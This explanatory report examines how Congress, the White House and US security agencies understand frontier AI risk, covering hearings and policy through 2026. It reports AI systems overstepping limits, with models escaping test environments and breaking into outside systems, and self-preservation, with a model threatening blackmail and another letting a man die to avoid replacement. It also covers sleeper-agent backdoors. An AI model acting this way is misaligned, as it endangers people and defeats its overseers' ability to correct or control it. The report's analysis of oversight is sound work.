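# How Congress, the White House and US national security agencies differ in their understanding of frontier AI risk

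## The people and offices involved, and what it means to grasp a risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software and answering questions about chemistry. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the leading models. No single office in the US federal government is in charge of frontier AI. Congress writes the laws and funds the agencies, the president and White House staff set policy, and various departments and agencies test the models, buy them or defend against them. People in these institutions disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, partly because they have different values and partly because they differ in what they know, what they have seen and what their jobs require.

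### Misuse, loss of control and self-improvement

"AI risk" can mean anything from a biased hiring tool to human extinction. Catastrophic risk is narrower and covers very large harm from AI, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. Existential risk is narrower still and covers only human extinction or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future.

Misuse means using AI to do harm. For example, a criminal group might have a model find an unknown flaw in a water company's software and then write a program to exploit it. In a one-page summary of an executive order on AI, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described advanced models that can do both steps on their own and run complex cyber operations with very little human input. The other standard worry is biological weapons, since a capable model could guide an untrained person through making one.

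Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. The harm starts with the system and doesn't require anyone to intend it. For example, a model given a hard test inside a sealed-off computer might find a way out and start using other people's machines to finish the job. Something close to this happened in the summer of 2026. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies then paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and safeguards. The models had shown the behaviour that worries researchers, but the incidents fell well short of catastrophe because people could still step in.

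Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. A model might design its successor, run the experiments and write the training code. The successor would then do the same job faster, and with each round human researchers would have less to do and less that they could check. This need not hurt anyone, but dangerous abilities could arrive before governments or companies have prepared for them. In *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), a report by the Florida television station WPLG, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, called recursive self-improvement the scariest prospect of all.

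Coxon and others fear that AI development will end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people across most tasks. President Trump, however, has tried to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), so a White House statement that uses the phrase may only be about today's chatbots.

These distinctions affect policy. Misuse involves a human adversary, and governments have long experience of spying on adversaries, prosecuting them and protecting their targets. Loss of control involves no such adversary, and an official can take misuse entirely seriously while regarding loss of control as science fiction.

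### Who does what

Congress has 535 voting members, 435 in the House of Representatives and 100 in the Senate. They pass bills, which the president can veto, but they can also influence AI policy without a new AI law. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) mentions the 12 annual bills that fund the government, the Senate's votes on the president's nominees, and investigations in both chambers. Committees do most of the detailed work. They hold hearings, question officials and company executives, and rewrite bills before the full chamber votes. Several committees deal with AI, including those for commerce, the armed services and intelligence. The majority party chooses the chairs, so a change of majority changes who decides which AI bills get a hearing.

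Members of Congress rely on their staff. Committee staff specialise by subject, but the aide who follows AI in a member's own office often follows several other subjects as well. The member may depend on that aide to word a bill and to judge whether a witness's claims make sense.

The executive branch is harder to map. Horizon, an organisation that places technical and policy specialists in federal offices, published a guide in June 2026 called *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* It warns that power in the White House is "somewhat informal and can shift quickly". Vice President JD Vance, for example, had no formal task in June's presidential directives on AI, but in April he and the Treasury secretary had questioned the heads of major technology companies about the security of their models. The main offices are described below, subject to that caution.

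| Office | What it does |
|---|---|
| White House chief of staff | Runs the president's staff and has a large say in what reaches the president. Susie Wiles, who held the post until November 2026, took part in talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model and, by press accounts, favoured a voluntary approach to oversight. |
| National Security Council (NSC) | Coordinates security policy across departments for the president. The national security adviser runs it; in mid-2026 that was Marco Rubio, who was also secretary of state. |
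| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | Makes cyber policy for the White House with a few dozen staff. It reportedly led much of the drafting of the June 2026 executive order on AI. |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Advises the president on science and technology. Its director, Michael Kratsios, also helps plan the computing power that security agencies need to run advanced AI. |
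| National Economic Council | Coordinates economic policy for the president, which brings in the effects of AI on growth, industry and jobs. |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Collects signals intelligence and secures classified networks. Its director decides which AI models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models" under the June order. |
| Pentagon | Buys and uses AI for the armed forces and writes the rules on autonomous weapons. The NSA is part of it, and the administration calls it the Department of War. |
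| Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies and leads their work on foreign AI, including rival countries' models. |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, among them cyber and biological ones, under voluntary agreements with the developers. It belongs to the Commerce Department. |
| Energy Department laboratories | Run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons and have classified facilities and experts on weapons of mass destruction. |
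| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defends most civilian federal networks and gives security guidance to 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water. |
| Treasury | Protects the banking and financial system. It also leads a new clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators look for software flaws and set the order of repairs. |

Treasury had very little to do with AI policy before the spring of 2026. Then Anthropic revealed a model with unusual hacking ability, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day. Horizon attributes the present line-up of offices to the fact that frontier models have so far transformed cyber security in particular. A scare over biology would bring in other offices. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, expects such a scare soon, though many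 specialists doubt it. Which offices are in charge therefore depends partly on which danger appeared first, and shouldn't be read as the government's settled ranking of the dangers.

### Four parts of grasping a risk

An official's grasp of a risk has four parts, and the same person can be strong in one and weak in another. The first is technical knowledge of how the models work, what they can do and where they fail. The second is access to evidence, such as test results, incident reports or intelligence. The third is which dangers the official recognises, and the fourth is how much weight the official gives each danger when it conflicts with other goals in a decision.

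Ellen Marsh, an invented official, runs a technology office in a federal department. She trained language models before she joined the government, and she can explain why a test might miss a model's ability. Her security clearance lets her read classified test results. She considers both misuse and loss of control possible dangers. After thinking it through, she judges that people are very unlikely to lose control of a model in the next ten years, and she spends her budget on repairing software. She may be wrong, but her judgment is informed, and she can give reasons for it that others can dispute.

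In another version of this example, Marsh is a lawyer who loses sleep over Coxon's warning and uses every meeting to press for a halt to AI development. She could not say what a model learns from or how anyone tests one, and she has never seen a test result. Her concern about loss of control strongly influences what she does, but she knows very little about it. She may still be right, even though she could not interpret the technical evidence.

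Other versions of Marsh are easy to find. One has the clearance and the technical training, but has spent twenty years chasing foreign hackers and has never considered that the model itself might be the threat. Another worries privately about loss of control but signs whatever her superiors send down. Her worry doesn't affect her decisions, so the danger has no weight for her in the sense that matters here.

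Each part also produces a different kind of evidence, and the kinds are easy to confuse. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to set up a course that would keep security staff literate in what frontier AI can and cannot do. The order is relevant to technical knowledge, but it doesn't prove that anyone has learned the material.

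Officials and staff also differ in what evidence they can see. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's analysis, describes the classified process by which Treasury, the NSA and CISA are to measure the cyber abilities of AI models. Because the process is classified, only a small group will see some of the best evidence. A legislative aide outside that group may know more about how the models work than a cleared official inside it, but still have to rely on press reports.

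Recognition is the easiest to misread, because a document can use a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense. In NSPM-11, the president requires that the AI systems security agencies adopt be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as people being able to monitor how a system runs and what it produces, and to take corrective action as needed. Engineers could require the same of ordinary machinery. Readers who have just learned about loss of control might take the word as official recognition of that risk, but the word alone does not show that the drafters had in mind a model that resists correction. The requirement would still help if a model ever did.

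WPLG reported in September 2026 that Trump had largely dismissed concerns about the speed of AI development and said the United States must not fall behind China. This is decent evidence of the relative weight he publicly gave the two dangers, but poor evidence of what his advisers had told him or how well he understood it.

Whether someone agrees with AI safety advocates therefore doesn't show whether they understand the risk. These advocates, many of them researchers, argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments should restrain it. Plenty of well-informed people reject some or all of their proposals. Horizon finds that people who follow the field closely tend to expect more capable models fairly soon but disagree strongly about policy and the exact pace. Others distrust the people giving the warnings, because AI companies have themselves talked up the threat to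 humanity. Fortune notes that sceptics see this partly as a way to make the products look all-powerful. Coxon denied that his own warning was a marketing stunt.

The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, endorsed the concern and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. His response shows which danger he recognises and that he gives it great weight. But neither endorsing nor dismissing the warning shows how much a senator knows about the technology. Better signs of understanding are whether a person can describe how the harm would come about, point to evidence for it, and say what would change their mind. Officials can meet or fail this standard whether they are alarmed or dismissive.

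### The main events of 2026

- **April:** Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company and the administration at first tried to restrict access to it, as Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, recounts.
- **June 2:** Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security, which set up a voluntary route for companies to share their most capable models with the government before release.
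- **June 5:** Trump issued NSPM-11, on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, a date that comes from the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026).
- **July:** AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models.
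- **September 8:** Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives, in posts that Fortune says reached more than 100 million people overnight.
- **October 4:** Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, at its head.
- **November 3:** Democrats won both the House and the Senate from the Republicans in the midterm elections, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats by the early count that Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, reported.
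- **November 6:** Trump said that Stephen Miller was replacing Wiles as chief of staff, according to LAist's *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff* (2026).
- **January 3, 2027:** The new Congress, the 120th, begins work on this date under the calendar in Democratic Whip Katherine Clark's *Majority Leader-Elect Clark Releases 2027 House Calendar* (2026), and until then the old Congress, with its Republican majorities, remains in office.

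## The views held in Congress: loss of control, competition with China, and doubt

Members of Congress tend to hold one of three views of frontier AI, and quite a few combine them. Some worry most that people could lose control of the technology. Others worry most that China will build the most capable systems first. Still others think the warnings are exaggerated, or that it is too early to legislate. Members of both parties hold each view.

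### Losing control of AI

The members who fear loss of control base their concern on how companies make the models. Engineers train a model on huge amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour rule by rule, and nobody can fully explain why it acts as it does. Testing helps, but a model may behave well in a test and badly elsewhere. If companies build systems more capable than the people overseeing them, and let those systems design their own successors, people could lose the ability to correct a fault they had missed.

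Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, has taken this argument further than most. In September 2026 he wrote to three Chinese AI companies that "neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology", according to *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. In the same letters he accused them of involvement in censorship and human rights abuses and of illicitly copying American models. On his reasoning, the United States has to bargain even with a government it distrusts, because a system that nobody controls is equally dangerous to both countries. In *US and China can't afford an AI arms race* (2026), an opinion piece for Fox News, Khanna proposed a treaty with five pillars, including a global pause on superintelligence. The treaty would also require all advanced models to have kill switches, which let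 people shut a system down.

Others came to the same fear through distrust of the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has spent his career attacking the political power of the very rich, and he treats AI as the newest example, with a few billionaires taking a gamble that nobody else agreed to. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, is his House partner on the proposed pause. In August 2026 Casar and other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reports that they asked whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. The question was well informed, because a company might retire a misbehaving model and still have the problem if that model had left notes or code where its successor would find them. The Democrats also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but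 only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange that.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, are both former state attorneys general with long records of taking on technology companies. Hawley also objects on religious and populist grounds. In a speech to a conservative conference in September 2025, he attacked transhumanism, the hope of using technology to carry people beyond their natural limits, as an elite creed opposed to the Christian idea that ordinary people have equal worth. That objection does not depend on whether a model might escape from a test, but the two senators' bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks that include loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this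 informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

These routes bring together unlikely allies. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both featured at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington in September 2026. The alliance is broad partly because its members want protection from different things. Someone who mainly distrusts the companies might feel safe if the government ran the models, but that would not reassure someone who fears that nobody can control the models.

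A few members came to the issue through science. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a physicist who designed computer chips and worked for more than twenty years at Fermilab, a national laboratory. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a degree in computer science. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, began taking university courses in machine learning in his seventies. In 2023 Lieu and Beyer backed a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without a human decision, and Lieu now wants every AI system to have a kill switch. Foster has worked on ways to track advanced chips after their sale. His immediate aim is to stop smuggling to China, though the same tools might one day help verify an international limit on AI training.

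Such training helps members judge a witness's technical claims, but members who have it still reach different conclusions. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, has for years played down the idea that the main danger is an army of evil robots. He also co-wrote a bill that would require large developers to state publicly whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

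Some members' understanding has changed considerably since 2023. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Blumenthal read a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. In July his subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who all discussed catastrophic dangers. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened nine closed forums for senators, including one on doomsday scenarios. By 2025 Blumenthal was sponsoring legislation on loss of control.

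### China getting ahead

Members who prioritize competition with China don't necessarily think AI is overhyped. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, explained his reasoning at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, in June 2026. Suppose an American company has a model that can find hidden software flaws, and a Chinese rival gets one six days later. Americans then have six days to find and fix the flaws in their own systems. If the Chinese model comes first, China has six days to exploit those flaws. "Even just that little bit makes a difference," Mast said (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Banks, an Indiana Republican who spoke at the same event, called the contest a moral race as well as an economic and military one.

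Someone who thinks this way can expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, within a few years and still oppose any slowdown. If AGI brings overwhelming economic and military power, the first country to have it will be able to dictate terms to the others, and China might not pause even if America did. So the closer AGI seems, the riskier a pause appears. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, made this argument about superintelligence at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). He predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and he wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project".

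The parties agree on much of this. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes bipartisan support at a June 11, 2026 hearing for keeping the American lead. Senators at the hearing discussed tighter export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, according to *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (New Kerala, 2026). Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, has also pressed for such controls. They fit the China-first view because they are meant to slow China without slowing American developers.

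Mast's six-day lead is useful for cyber attacks, where the side that has the tool first can use it for repair or attack. It helps much less against loss of control, because extra days with a model that its makers cannot control are no advantage. The case for racing therefore assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that whoever builds the most powerful system will be able to control it.

They reply, reasonably, that a country in the lead has time to work on safety and has more say over the rules. As Representative Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in 2025, "it is going to be hard to regulate from behind". But a lead improves safety only if the country is willing to give up part of that lead, and members who oppose any slowdown have already ruled that out.

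### The "two races" hearing of June 2025

These positions came up together at a hearing on June 25, 2025, held by the House China committee, which studies America's rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party. The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened by comparing AI to the space race. The three witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

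Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first is a commercial race for economic, military and diplomatic advantage, which a country can win. The second is the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result. A politician who accepts this distinction can be tough on chips and trade and still favour talks with Beijing about superintelligence. Beall wanted a classified programme to test models for loss of control and for use as weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he would consider a "narrow dialogue" with China, with measures to verify what each side was doing.

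Beall was blunter in the written testimony that the U.S. House of Representatives published. He said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the country might need a treaty. He left both remarks out of his spoken statement, perhaps because the committee exists to compete with China.

The problem with this argument is that the same companies are in both races, using the same chips and often the same models. Beall called for "deregulation and acceleration" to win the commercial race, which could easily bring superintelligence closer. His partial answer, given to Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, was that the two countries' relative speed is what matters, so America could take more care at home if it also slowed China down. That would preserve the American lead, but it would not show anyone how to control superintelligence.

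Clark argued that winning was "necessary, but not sufficient". He thought companies could build AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. He also described an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that the set-up was extreme and that nobody had yet seen this behaviour in the real world, but said models from every major developer had acted similarly in tests.

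Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and a surgeon, had read about the experiment and asked whether he should worry. Clark said no, because American companies do such research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could change its behavior after six months. Clark said that researchers had shown how to plant such a "sleeper agent" in a model, and that checking a single model would take an Anthropic team about a month. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. His unease was reasonable, because publishing a fault does not repair it. The blogger thezvi also objects in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, that Clark never explained why Dunn shouldn't worry.

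Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was then the committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. He played a clip that he introduced as coming from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight a "rogue AI army", then said that China was pushing to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". This conflated two dangers, because an army that had escaped human control would not be working for the Chinese Communist Party. His questioning was sharper. He asked Clark about another Anthropic experiment, in which an AI named Alex could avoid replacement by letting a man named Kyle die. Clark talked about extreme circumstances and edge cases until Krishnamoorthi got him to confirm that Alex had chosen to save itself.

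Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican and a lawyer, probably asked the best question of the morning. He explained, correctly, that a modern AI system in effect writes its own rules, whereas a programmer once wrote each one. He expected AI to do its own research and development soon, and to solve problems in ways that people sometimes can't control. He asked how the United States could harness this ability while keeping it from China. Clark answered that if a system occasionally tries blackmail, nobody would want it to design its own successor. Moran then asked what red line China must not cross. Beall said it was the point at which an AGI-level system could "build itself and build its successors", and Moran agreed.

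Moran had no technical training but had given a fair account of recursive self-improvement. He spoke of it, though, as something to harness at home and prevent in China, even though the danger Beall described would exist in either country. Moran still combines the two concerns. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), an Axios report, names him as Lieu's partner on the kill-switch bill and quotes him as saying "we need AI to flourish". These positions are compatible because a kill switch restrains a system that has gone wrong and otherwise leaves developers free to build.

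Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He saw the fear as a reason to go faster, and asked whether getting safety right might make America lose the race. Fox Business put the same trade-off in its headline, *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Clark compared safety work to airbags and seat belts, which help to sell cars. Johnson wanted to believe him but turned to Mahnken, who agreed "absolutely" that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. Mahnken also suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks, but he offered no evidence.

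Clark's comparison works better for faults that customers notice than for a danger to everyone, because a company that pays to prevent a worldwide disaster gains little over a rival that doesn't.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia could lose control of their own AI systems, with consequences for the whole world even if the United States managed its own systems well. She also asked whether such a failure in any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI actor that everyone would have to contend with. The rest of the hearing had mostly passed over this possibility, which undercuts the idea that a Chinese system would necessarily serve the Chinese government. But Tokuda had used up her time on agency budgets and the cost of infrastructure, and she had to request the answers in writing. Moulton, who wanted an agreement on AI modelled on the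 Geneva Conventions, ran out of time just as Beall got to superintelligence.

Khanna asked whether high-risk AI should face mandatory independent checks, even if they only confirmed that a company was meeting its own standards. Clark said it was too early because companies and government first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. Khanna then named jobs as one of his greatest concerns, and Beall replied that he feared people would become "unemployable".

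On balance, the members' questions show that they were aware of the subject but had less command of it. Several knew about particular experiments, and Moran and Tokuda reasoned well about what might follow from them. Far fewer challenged a weak answer, and the discussion kept returning to China even when the danger did not depend on China. The blogger thezvi thought the talk was mostly rhetoric about democracy and winning, but he also found excellent questions, which he called unusual for Congress. He partly blamed Clark, who he thought kept holding back what members needed to hear.

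Questions at a hearing are an imperfect test of what a member of Congress understands. thezvi wondered whether Krishnamoorthi knew that Americans can run the Chinese model DeepSeek on their own machines without sending data to China. A reader replied that congressional staff had asked many smart questions about whether even locally run copies might contain hidden backdoors. The reader also doubted that five minutes of questions showed all that Krishnamoorthi understood.

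### The Oversight roundtable of April 2026

Ten months later, the anxiety had spread to members with no special interest in AI. On April 16, 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and companies that use the technology. Anthropic had just revealed its Mythos model, and several members openly worried about its hacking ability. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news story on the California Democrat's website, describes the discussion.

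Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work. Beall, back as a panellist, warned that the country could lose its edge if Congress ignored the national security concerns.

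Crane clearly recognised the possibility of catastrophe, but he asked what people believed, and the reply was a statement of belief. Moran had asked in 2025 about a specific step, AI doing its own research, so the answer he got included a specific danger and a point at which to set a limit.

John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that AI might stop the American military from using lethal force because it had judged doing so to be immoral. This is close to loss of control, even if he would not have used the phrase, because the machine would be acting on its own judgment against its users' wishes. Whether it counts as loss of control depends on whether commanders could override the machine. McGuire and Khanna had very different disasters in mind, but the engineering problem is much the same for both.

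The other questions covered many subjects. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, asked about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about pornographic images that use someone's likeness. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and AI's demand for energy. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. Min feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress failed to prepare for what constituents were about to feel. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, could imagine that in ten years "the house is on fire" and had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits.

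These are real issues, and members are supposed to raise their constituents' worries. With so many subjects in one session, though, nobody followed Crane's question by asking how the destruction might happen or what would count as a warning sign. The same day, the China committee held a hearing on China's campaign to steal American AI. Khanna pressed witnesses there on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026).

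### The hearing on an agreement with China

By September 2026 Khanna had replaced Krishnamoorthi as the China committee's ranking member. On September 23, the day before President Trump was due to meet Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House, Khanna convened a virtual hearing on a binding and verifiable agreement to pace the development of AI. The committee's Democrats listed loss of control and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, among the risks that both countries share. A ranking member cannot compel witnesses, so the event carried less weight than a hearing called by the chairman. It still marked a change in what the committee's Democrats were willing to discuss. An agreement with China was the subject of the whole session, whereas in 2025 Beall had mentioned talks with China near the end of his statement, as something to consider in an emergency.

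All eleven Democrats on the committee urged Trump to make AI a central topic of the meeting. Seventeen Democratic senators asked him to seek common rules for testing advanced systems and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

After the hearing, Khanna sent a new set of questions to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. He asked whether they were developing systems that could improve themselves, when they expected to reach AGI or superintelligence, and whether they could disable a system that escaped control. He asked whether they tested models on computers cut off from outside networks and screened them for dangerous biological abilities. He also asked whether they would help develop ways to verify an agreement and would admit independent inspectors. He wrote separately to the Director of National Intelligence.

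These questions are clearly better than those of June 2025 because inspectors could check many of the answers. Khanna recognized that an agreement is worth little unless each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. He is concerned about jobs as well as loss of control. IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026) reports that, at a later session on China, AI and cyber risks, he called on Congress to regulate and tax AI to protect them.

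Khanna's plan is weakest on whether China would take part. He had earlier asked the same three companies to join American laboratories in slowing down until safeguards caught up, and none replied by his deadline of September 22. He argued that each refusal strengthened the case for a binding treaty between the governments. A member who thinks like Mast could equally conclude that China will not slow down. The companies' silence towards a foreign legislator is weak evidence for either conclusion, because the Chinese government would decide whether to sign. It had agreed in the spring to formal talks on AI, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead. If he is right, that is the best argument for keeping the lead, even for people who want a treaty.

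### Overstated warnings and premature laws

On September 15, 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon's warning, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, explained why he opposed a slowdown. Roll Call reports that he thought concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said the companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to, but government could not impose a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China".

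Johnson's doubt about the danger and his fear of China are separate arguments, and the second makes his faith in self-regulation harder to defend. He thinks that a country that slows down alone will fall behind its rival. The same is true of a company, so even an executive who sincerely wanted to slow down would be under pressure not to. That pressure is one of the main reasons people give for a rule that binds every company at once. Johnson could reply that a national rule wouldn't bind China, which is a fair point against a one-sided moratorium but no reason to think that companies will police themselves.

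The Senate majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, sounds much less dismissive. He was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on an AI bill that he considered the "right approach", and he doubted only that it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, pointed to other priorities and the short time left before the election. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, wondered whether the parties could agree. These reasons concern votes and the calendar, and are little evidence of how dangerous the three senators think AI is. Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day, which suggests that the subject ranked fairly low.

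Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, disputed Trump's description of the issue as a "hoax". But he wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself before Congress turned some of its rules into law.

A better argument for waiting than Johnson's is that if legislators require a safety test before anyone knows how to measure the danger, they may give the public false comfort and fix a bad test in law. Clark, whose company takes catastrophic risk seriously, made roughly this argument to Khanna in 2025. Mahnken warned the same committee against letting fear stifle American enterprise. Beall argued instead that modest limits now could prevent an overreaction later. He cited nuclear power, where he said light regulation led to an accident, which then led to crippling rules.

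The case for waiting has weakened. Clark wanted tests agreed by June 2026, and that date has passed. In 2025 he could also tell members that the alarming behaviour had appeared only in artificial experiments, but this was no longer true after the test escapes of summer 2026. Doubters can still reply that people stepped in. The incidents do not prove Coxon's prediction, but they make it harder to dismiss loss of control as something that happens only in the laboratory.

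One Democratic doubter, the ranking member of a committee, told Axios on condition of anonymity, "I think he's wrong," referring to Coxon, and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker also said that Capitol Hill needs "a better handle" on AI. The comment about credibility is a judgment about the messenger, which is understandable because politicians hear many alarming forecasts and most come to nothing. The lawmaker offered no reason to think that people would keep control of more capable systems, and did not want to assign staff to find out, saying it "would be a waste" for them to learn about AI extensively if a proposed select committee could "do that work for me". Ranking members often become chairs when their party wins a majority, so this lawmaker may well be running a committee from January.

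## The White House view: American leadership first, with security checks added in 2026

Speaker Johnson's fear of losing the lead to China also underlies White House AI policy. Trump's officials treat American leadership as a security interest in its own right. They expect AI to strengthen a country's economy, weapons and defences against hacking, so the country that leads in AI will be safer than its rivals. On this view, early regulation would put that lead at risk by delaying American companies. A company that has to wait for official approval earns less from each model and has less to spend on the next one, while its Chinese competitors carry on.

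The administration adds that the law already covers the known harms. Fraud and hacking, for example, are crimes whether or not someone uses AI to commit them. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), describes the policy as limited intervention until evidence showed that existing law could not steer AI towards the country's economic and security goals.

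This last argument applies better to misuse than to loss of control. To convict a hacker, prosecutors generally have to show that a person meant to get into the computer. When AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI in July 2026, there may have been no person who meant to do so. A victim could still sue the company, but only after the damage, and a lawsuit does little good if the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

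David Sacks, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, was the policy's best-known advocate as Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until late March 2026. Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, worked with him as a senior AI adviser, and Ryan Baasch, a lawyer, handled technology policy at the National Economic Council. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks believes that any federal regulation will harm American innovation and that the race with China may be existential. He also distrusts people who warn about AI. In October 2025 he described Anthropic's safety advocacy as "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to the law firm Jones Walker. Regulatory capture means bending the rules to suit one's own company. Anthropic might well gain from rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow,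 but that does not affect whether its models are dangerous.

### From the repeal of Biden's order to the preemption order

On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI. Biden had asked developers to run safety evaluations and to report on models with potential military uses, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* recounts. Three days later Trump signed a replacement that made it national policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance". In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" rather than "by hand-wringing about safety".

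Biden's AI Safety Institute survived the Trump administration's first year under a new name, CAISI, and went on testing models. Trump's main statement of AI policy, *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, also covered safety more than its reputation suggests. Axios therefore slightly overstated the change when it concluded that the administration spent that year dismantling every meaningful safety effort Biden had built.

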